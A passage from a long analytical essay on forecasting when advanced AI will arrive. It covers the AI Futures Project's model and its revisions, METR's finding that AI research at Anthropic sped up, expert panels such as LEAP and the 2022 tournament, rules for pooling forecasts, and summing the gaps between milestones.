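Even if AI were giving engineers almost no help today, the forecast date would be only two years later. The starting point has little effect on the date when growth is exponential, so anyone forecasting a much later date has to argue that growth will slow down. In the full model, growth speeds up because AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up the research that improves AI.

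### Adjusting for unknown errors

None of the forecasters simply adopts the model's output. In August 2026 they held these distributions for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Adjustment to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | One month earlier, slightly narrower |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | Chance by January 2030 cut from 70% to 60% |
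| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Later, for unknown errors and possible shortages of data |

Their 10% dates for full coding automation are only five months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland lengthens his forecast because the group's 2025 model had given December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder". He had pushed that date to 2030 on instinct, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to right. Halstead made his cut because 70% felt too confident, and he also worried that AI's unreliability might become the bottleneck.

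These adjustments for unknown errors mostly make the dates later, but correcting the biggest error found since the group published the model makes them earlier.

### How the dates moved

The group's medians have moved later and then earlier again since it published the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (start of rapid self-improvement) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
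| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | 2032 (Automated Coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date of 2028 comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. At the launch, the post said the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts and suggested treating it as something like an 80th-percentile fast case.

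In 2025, the forecasters moved to later dates mainly because of the new model, and only secondarily because of new evidence. They had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In April 2026 they moved back to earlier dates because coding had progressed faster than they expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

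The group also checks its forecast by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario and stretching the remaining schedule accordingly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that uplift, the measure closest to what the scenario was about, had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction were raising the average. One of the scenario's authors answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is fair evidence that AI is useful in general, but it doesn't show that AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario.

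### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR published better evidence on that point on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

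Their finding that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 its scores had been climbing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

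Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR thought that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace of progress has risen by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

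They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
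| Extend employees' own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors concluded that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Expert panels give dates decades later for comparable AI.

The first row deserves the least trust. Discarding the simulations that don't match the evidence removes more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations and leaves the forecast dependent on a few extreme ones. This procedure is sound when the model is roughly right, but the authors looked for what had gone wrong with this model and reached no firm conclusion. The straight-line methods don't depend on those extreme simulations, but most rely on one company's figures, and a few months of fast progress can look like a trend.

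How far a forecaster should move also depends on how strong METR's evidence is. Suppose Kokotajlo was right in August to give a speed-up of 1.7 a 4% chance, and that METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the true speed-up is that large as it is if the speed-up is smaller. The updated probability is then

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96 \times 1} \approx 29\%$$

If the evidence is fifty times as likely, the answer is 68%. Both ratios are invented, and the August model may have deserved little trust to begin with. But the calculation shows why the redactions are a serious problem for a forecaster. METR's staff could judge how strong all the evidence was, while everyone else can see only one benchmark trend and has to trust METR about the rest.

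### How much AI is speeding up researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so if training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn requires both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple economic formula that treats the two as equally important, the rate of software progress *R* depends on labour *L* and experimental compute *C* like this:

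$$R \propto L^{1/2} \times C^{1/2}$$

If *C* stays on trend, making *R* two to three times as large takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which led Cotra to a figure of around 10. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported 12.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed this argument and then turned against it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out *training* compute as the cause but not *experimental* compute. A company whose researchers had become much faster would be foolish not to give them more chips for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling *C* relative to its trend would halve the labour needed, to between 2 and 4.5 times. Tadepalli cites a more detailed model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which doubling experimental compute makes overall progress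 1.24 times as fast. That would be a real contribution but would still leave a factor of about 1.5 to explain.

Tadepalli also doesn't find the reported uplifts credible. Under Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast because of AI would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would sacrifice 40% of their team to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

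This is a good reason to give little weight to the polls, in which staff answered by adding emoji to a message. But the OpenAI figure also has faults. It comes from another company, and it compares new AI with older AI instead of with no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Estimates from 1.3 to 12 mostly show that nobody knows how much faster the researchers are working. The evidence that the *models* are improving faster is better than the evidence about why.

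Tadepalli's remaining evidence on this point is that Google DeepMind's public models caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's during 2026. If a lead in AI that helps with research were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This counts somewhat against the idea that the leader pulls away for good, though a company can also catch up by spending more on chips.

### From AI research to everything else

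Tadepalli argues that even if AI does take over AI research in 2027, METR's report has no bearing on whether it then quickly becomes better than experts at everything else. People who expect a long wait usually think AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect, and someone who held that view in October had no reason to drop it in November.

The AI Futures Project's own model is weak at translating AI research ability into general ability, a step the group described as very rough when it published the model. The November forecast nevertheless relies heavily on that step. A forecaster who gives SAR a 70% chance by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance must think that, if SAR arrives by then, TED-AI has a 71% chance of following by the same date. Tadepalli could accept the forecast for SAR but still reject the 71% chance that TED-AI follows.

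The usual reply is that a SAR would be used to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026) takes this view in *Quickly, There's No Time* and expects TED-AI or something stronger to follow quickly. The reply is persuasive for work that AI can practise and check on a computer. It is much less persuasive for skills that depend on slow feedback from the world, and many of the tasks in "virtually all cognitive tasks" require such skills.

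Even the research loop may slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of chips refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which some economists have made, but not the more plausible claim that shortages appear later, when labour has outgrown experimental compute by a wider margin. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without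 more chips.

Davidson adds that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up, but doubts that AI is the cause, should conclude that progress has become easier, which would strengthen the third link. This doesn't quite answer Tadepalli's alternative explanation, that Anthropic put more chips into experiments. In that case, more input would have produced more output without any link becoming stronger.

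The evidence supports an early date for SAR much better than an early date for TED-AI. Mowshowitz, who takes METR's findings very seriously, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His estimate seems more reasonable than "likely in 2027", because the data come from a single company and are partly redacted. Giving TED-AI as much as a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 requires confidence in the least tested part of the model.

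### What a conditional date is good for

The best argument for leaving slowdowns out is that the forecast becomes easier to check. If someone gives 2030 as an all-things-considered date and AI arrives in 2035, the forecaster may have misjudged the technology or only the politics. In November, the AI Futures Project's model got a clearer test than most AI forecasts get, because politics couldn't explain its error. The model had given a low probability to a particular speed-up by a particular month, the best available measurement pointed to that speed-up, and the group said within a week that its model had been wrong.

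A conditional date is also more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down. A government needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and a forecast that already includes the chance of government action can't provide that.

Conditions work best when people can observe whether they hold. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Evaluators can test whether AI has matched those researchers, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their update on public models, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

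The August condition, "as fast as is technically feasible", is much vaguer. Taken literally, it never holds, because companies always spend some of their chips and staff on products and safety testing. The November update instead assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A depression that cut off investment would violate the August condition but not the November one, because nobody would have chosen it. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by 2028, people could dispute whether companies had slowed down substantially. The authors are also calling for a pause (their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes one route), and if they succeed, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

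Readers also tend to miss the condition. Lifland and colleagues headlined their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The assumption about slowdowns is in the text, but a reader who sees only the headline will take it for an unconditional prediction. Since the authors want to prevent such an explosion, they have more reason than most to include the condition in the title.

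A reader who wants an unconditional date can't always recover it by multiplying by the chance of no slowdown, because fast progress may itself provoke one. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and AI arrives by 2030 only if progress is fast and nobody slows it down. If governments have a 40% chance of stepping in when progress is fast and a 10% chance when it is slow, the overall chance of a slowdown is 25%. Simple multiplication gives

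$$50\% \times 75\% = 37.5\%$$

but the correct answer uses the chance of no slowdown in the fast case:

$$50\% \times 60\% = 30\%$$

The forecaster's 50% is sound in both calculations. The error comes from treating politics as independent of the technology, which is least realistic in scenarios where AI arrives early.

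## Pooling the views of many forecasters

The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends on one group's model and largely on one company's data. A forecaster who thinks no single model deserves that much trust can ask many informed people for a date and combine their answers. In principle, the combined date needs no separate adjustment for slowdowns or wars, because anyone who says when something *will* happen should already have allowed for whatever might delay or prevent it.

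### What the experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters that also includes members of the public for comparison. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and produced the forecast of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if AGI comes.

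The definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also has to be commercially available, so a system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count.

Multiplying the two parts of the forecast gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median date, assuming it does arrive by then, was 2047, so their overall chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40%.

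Multiplying these medians isn't strictly valid, because the median answers to two questions can come from different forecasters. A hypothetical panel of three illustrates the error this can cause.

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the last column is 27%. The product is too high here because the panelist who is surest of AGI also expects it latest. If A and C swapped their answers in the middle column, the last column would read 90%, 40% and 6%, and its median would equal the product of the other two medians. Real panelists' answers are probably more like the swapped ones, since people who are confident about AGI tend to expect it soon. So 40% by 2050 is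 probably close, but we would need the individual answers to be sure.

Panelists were also forecasting their own agreement, because they gave the chance that more than half of them will say AGI exists. A panel could take years to agree about something that has already happened. Ord compares reaching AGI to climbing into a cloud on a mountain, where the mist thickens so gradually that hikers can't say when they entered it. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that AI had already reached AGI, but a few months later the median expert gave about a one in five chance that the panel would agree on that by 2039.

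### A vote share mistaken for a probability

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and guessed what share of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match to what had happened. The average guess for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a vote share isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of them will. One of the survey's authors first defended the presentation, arguing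 that the panel's later judgement was the standard for what had happened. The blogger titotal also raised the objection, and in December 2025 the institute changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake.

The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this fault, because the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree.

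In the same post, the critic objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load the dishwasher. The critic feared that, with no option for stagnation, respondents would treat this scenario as the minimum and shift all their answers upwards. The survey's author replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Such anchoring is a reasonable worry about any survey, but it would have made the panel overestimate progress, and the panel mostly underestimated it on the questions that have since resolved.

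### Whether the date already includes slowdowns

The institute's summary of the eighth wave mentions no assumption about peace or regulation, so a careful panelist should have allowed for the possibility of war or regulation. The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which would have reminded panelists of these possibilities. But a published median doesn't show how many years, if any, panelists added for a pause or a war.

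Suppose a reader believes there is a 30% chance that some disaster or ban prevents AGI before 2050. If the panel ignored this possibility, the reader should cut the panel's 40% to 28%. But if the panelists had already made the same allowance, cutting the figure again would count the risk twice. The right figure could be anywhere from 28% to 40%, and the published results don't narrow that range.

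Other surveys are no easier to interpret. Grace and colleagues told AI researchers to assume no major disruption to science when they estimated the date by which tasks would be automated, so that date is conditional on the assumption. For the three LEAP scenarios, the institute told panelists to consider what AI can do, even if regulation or social norms prevent people from using it that way. Panelists were therefore meant to ignore delays in adoption, but it is unclear whether they should have accounted for a ban on *developing* AI.

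Including the possibility of war in a forecast doesn't always push the date back. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, some teams argued that war could bring AGI sooner by starting an arms race.

Asking the same panelists for two dates, one assuming no slowdown and one without any condition, would show whether they had allowed for slowdowns. If the dates were the same, the panelists had probably ignored slowdowns or thought them very unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional questions like these because governments need to know how their choices would change the outcome. Language models mostly drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, whose staff checked it. LEAP has started to collect some relevant estimates. In its ninth wave, covered in Forecasting Research Institute's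 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model, but this doesn't measure how much later AGI would come.

### Ord's broad timelines

Ord draws a different lesson from the disagreement among experts, arguing in the Forethought essay that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

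Ord gives two arguments for a broad range of dates. First, very smart and well-informed people disagree about the date, and many of them come from different fields with evidence that no one person is well placed to judge. Anyone with a narrow range is assuming that nearly all of those who disagree are wrong. Second, the experts' own distributions are already broad. Ord looked at a 2023 collection of leading estimates, and the 80% interval in every one was at least 50 years wide.

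Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than simply mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. All three dated AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved later and Erdil earlier, which is what one would hope to see if the truth lay somewhere between them. (By November Kokotajlo had moved earlier again.)

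A mixture of this kind is wider than a typical expert's own distribution. For any quantity *X*, such as a benchmark score, and equally weighted experts,

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of the experts' means}$$

The first term is each expert's uncertainty and the second is the disagreement between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that each accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts. The pooled variance is then about twice the average individual variance, and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.4 times a typical expert's. An expert who took colleagues' views as seriously as Ord recommends would have to widen their own forecast by roughly 40%.

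Ord's argument works best when nobody can tell which experts are more reliable. If one camp is repeatedly right about the next two years, giving every camp equal weight ignores that record. Ord also doesn't say how much of his long tail comes from pauses and wars. He describes a world in 2035 where China may have invaded Taiwan and a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading companies, but mostly to show how different the world could be if AI arrives late. He considers it a common mistake to forecast when AI *could* arrive instead of when it *will*, so his 2038 figure presumably allows for such events.

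### Averaging probabilities or odds

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. Their average is 32.5%. The main alternative is to convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives their geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.60}{0.40}} \approx 0.281 \qquad \frac{0.281}{1 + 0.281} \approx 22\%$$

The gap becomes much larger when one forecast is extreme. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead of 5%, the average falls only slightly, to 30%, while the geometric mean of the odds drops to under 4%. A panel of three or more forecasters can also report the median, as LEAP does. The median stays the same no matter how extreme the outliers are.

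In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, which beat both the average and the median in two large tests. It also lets a group update as a single consistent reasoner would. If forecasters agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, pooling their forecasts before or after updating on it gives the same answer. Finally, it gives weight to confident forecasts, which is useful because an expert who says 0.1% may know something that someone who says 60% doesn't.

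*Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) argues against pooling odds. Its main objection is that the pooled probabilities may not add up to one. The essay's example can be adapted to dates. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2070, or later (including never). Three forecasters each give 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every period should get a third, but pooling the odds gives each one about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Scaling the numbers up to 100% fixes the total, but the pooled chance of AGI before 2040 then depends on how many other periods the survey included.

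The essay also explains that averaging is exactly right when one of several models is roughly correct and nobody knows which. Sevilla accepts this exception and uses AI as the example. Someone who makes one forecast assuming that transformative AI will resemble today's systems, and another assuming that it will come from emulated beings, should average the two probabilities, which gives a scenario mixture.

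Both rules fail in some cases. Suppose two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end up at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against and the right answer is 10%. Any kind of average would give 25%. A commenter on the essay simulated another case, in which all the experts watch the same evidence arrive but some see more of it than others. Pooling the odds did better in that case, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the people who had seen the most.

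Forecasters disagree about AI dates partly because they have different evidence and partly because they have different views of how AI develops. Anthropic's researchers have seen evidence that other people haven't, which favours averaging the odds. But most of the gap between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2060 comes from disagreement over whether automated research will soon carry over to everything else. Averaging the probabilities is the better rule for that kind of disagreement, and Ord's mixture does the same.

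Sevilla adds that the weights matter more than the choice of pooling rule. On hundreds of resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching rules did. The choice of crowd matters at least as much as the weights, and can move the date far more than any pooling rule does. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 nearly 2,000 forecasts on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. That median is more than twenty years earlier than LEAP's unconditional median. Some of the gap comes from Metaculus's definition of AGI, which 80,000 Hours criticises.

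### The 2022 tournament

The best test of an expert panel on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute held in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes its design. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

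| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Only five AI experts answered about Bostrom, and nine about advanced AI.

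Discussion during the tournament narrowed the superforecasters' disagreement about the date of advanced AI. The spread of their medians shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they had found the best arguments, but the reward for predicting other people's answers would also have encouraged agreement.

Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm it by 2050. The later survey defined AGI more strictly, as AI cheap enough and good enough to replace human labour fully, so these two answers don't strictly contradict each other. But the later survey also produced a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070 and a 3% chance that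 it would by 2100, which is inconsistent because an event can't become less likely when it has thirty more years to happen. When probabilities are small and questions are hard, people don't seem to have a stable number in mind.

The first 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares how much probability each group assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

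| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are weaker evidence than they look because they all reflect the same surprise, how quickly language models improved. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it turned out to be, and far more carbon capture than there was. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

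Pooling did help. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, although it didn't beat simply extending the current trend. Pooling can't remove an error that everybody shares, however. If each of *n* forecasters makes the same error *b* plus an independent personal error with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

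With a hundred forecasters, the second term falls to a hundredth of its size, while the first stays the same. Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, so most of their error was probably in the first term.

### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel also underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. AI had already reached 53% on the benchmark by the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

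Todd, who is also on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the speed of AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Developments they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still too slow. He had expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

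AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar reward. LEAP's median expert expected faster progress, giving a 60% chance in 2025 that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven.

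Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. That is a reason to trust panels more on economic displacement than on AI capabilities. Todd's list also covers a period when AI progress sped up, so forecasts that extended the older trend look too slow. A reader who scored 2010s forecasts of self-driving cars would probably have given the enthusiasts less weight.

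Still, the errors are large enough to affect how one reads the 2050 date. If, for illustration, LEAP's experts expect everything to take twice as long as it will, then halving the wait from spring 2026 moves the conditional median from 2050 to 2038 and the unconditional one from about 2057 to about 2042. The misses on benchmarks were often worse than a factor of two. But AI can be trained for benchmarks, while AGI as LEAP defines it has to master every desk job, including those where feedback is slow. And if part of the panel's long wait is an allowance for war or regulation, faster progress on benchmarks doesn't justify shortening that part. Some correction is justified, but halving the whole wait is probably too much.

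The panelists have been slowly revising their views. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked them how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters are also no longer the more sceptical group about dates. In 2022 their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier.

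AI forecasters may soon be stronger competition for human panels. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well they do on conditional questions, which a forecaster would need to separate the effects of slowdowns from those of the technology. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose long-range dates deserve trust, and this applies to AI forecasters too.

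LEAP's date is also already old. The eighth wave closed almost six months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Some of its forecasts were out of date even sooner. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3 hours and 24 minutes, with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If recent forecasts deserve more weight, as Sevilla found, then 2050 should now count for less than it did in May, and a panel answering the same question today would probably give an earlier year.

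## Adding up the gaps between milestones

The panel's 2050 date is for AGI, and most of what people fear or hope for from AI would come later. A forecaster can date a later event by forecasting when AGI will arrive, forecasting the delay between AGI and that event, and adding the two. Scott Alexander's June 2026 list on Astral Codex Ten gives enough numbers to try this, although he doesn't add them himself.

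He gives AGI, meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in some sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and isn't good at acting on its own. The trend in METR's time horizons suggests that these faults are shrinking fast. The later dates allow for a hidden obstacle to progress, a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, and the chance that he is wrong about everything.

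### Four gaps that all start at AGI

| What follows AGI | 25% chance the gap is under | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technology in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

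Alexander calls the first of these the diffusion gap. It could be short because AGI can help with its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire an IT department, but AGI could do the integration work and train the staff itself. He thinks regulation accounts for much of the chance that the gap exceeds three years and nearly all of the chance that it exceeds ten, but he puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's self-driving cars at only about five years. He gives no 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

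He expects AI to surpass the top geniuses sooner than that. In chess and Go, programs went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. This gap could be longer if training data written by humans makes it hard to exceed the human level, or if AI remains very good at some parts of a job and very bad at others. His median for this gap is four years, against ten for diffusion, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before ordinary AGI has spread through the economy.

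Alexander calls the third milestone Bostromian superintelligence, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Given its own laboratories and factories in 2030, such an AI would have the technology of 2130 by 2031. The main reason to expect a long wait is that technology normally advances by tinkering. Many people have to work with one generation of tools before anyone has the ideas for the next, and if each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a hundred of them into a year. Alexander replies that progress has sped up by many orders of magnitude since about 4000 BC, so such a speedup must be possible in theory.

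All four gaps start at AGI, so adding them together would count the same years several times. Reaching the point of no return probably requires either widespread superhuman AI or Bostromian superintelligence that has spread to some unknown extent. Alexander describes his figures for the point of no return as a hand-wavy attempt to multiply some of the other figures.

Interpolating between Alexander's figures gives superhuman AI a 42% chance of arriving within three years of AGI, and diffusion has a 25% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen is 10% within three years and 38% within ten. If they always go together, those probabilities rise to 25% and 50%, the same figures he gives for the point of no return. The route through Bostromian superintelligence could also explain the gap between the independent estimates and his figures. But Alexander seems to have already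 assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a scenario that is fast in one respect is fast in every respect.

### Working the sum

The obvious calculation is 2034 plus ten years, which puts the point of no return in 2044. But the median of a sum is not usually the sum of the medians. The full calculation goes through every possible AGI date *T* and asks how likely the gap *G* is to fit into the time remaining:

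$$P(T + G \le 2050) = \sum_t P(T = t) \times P(G \le 2050 - t \mid T = t)$$

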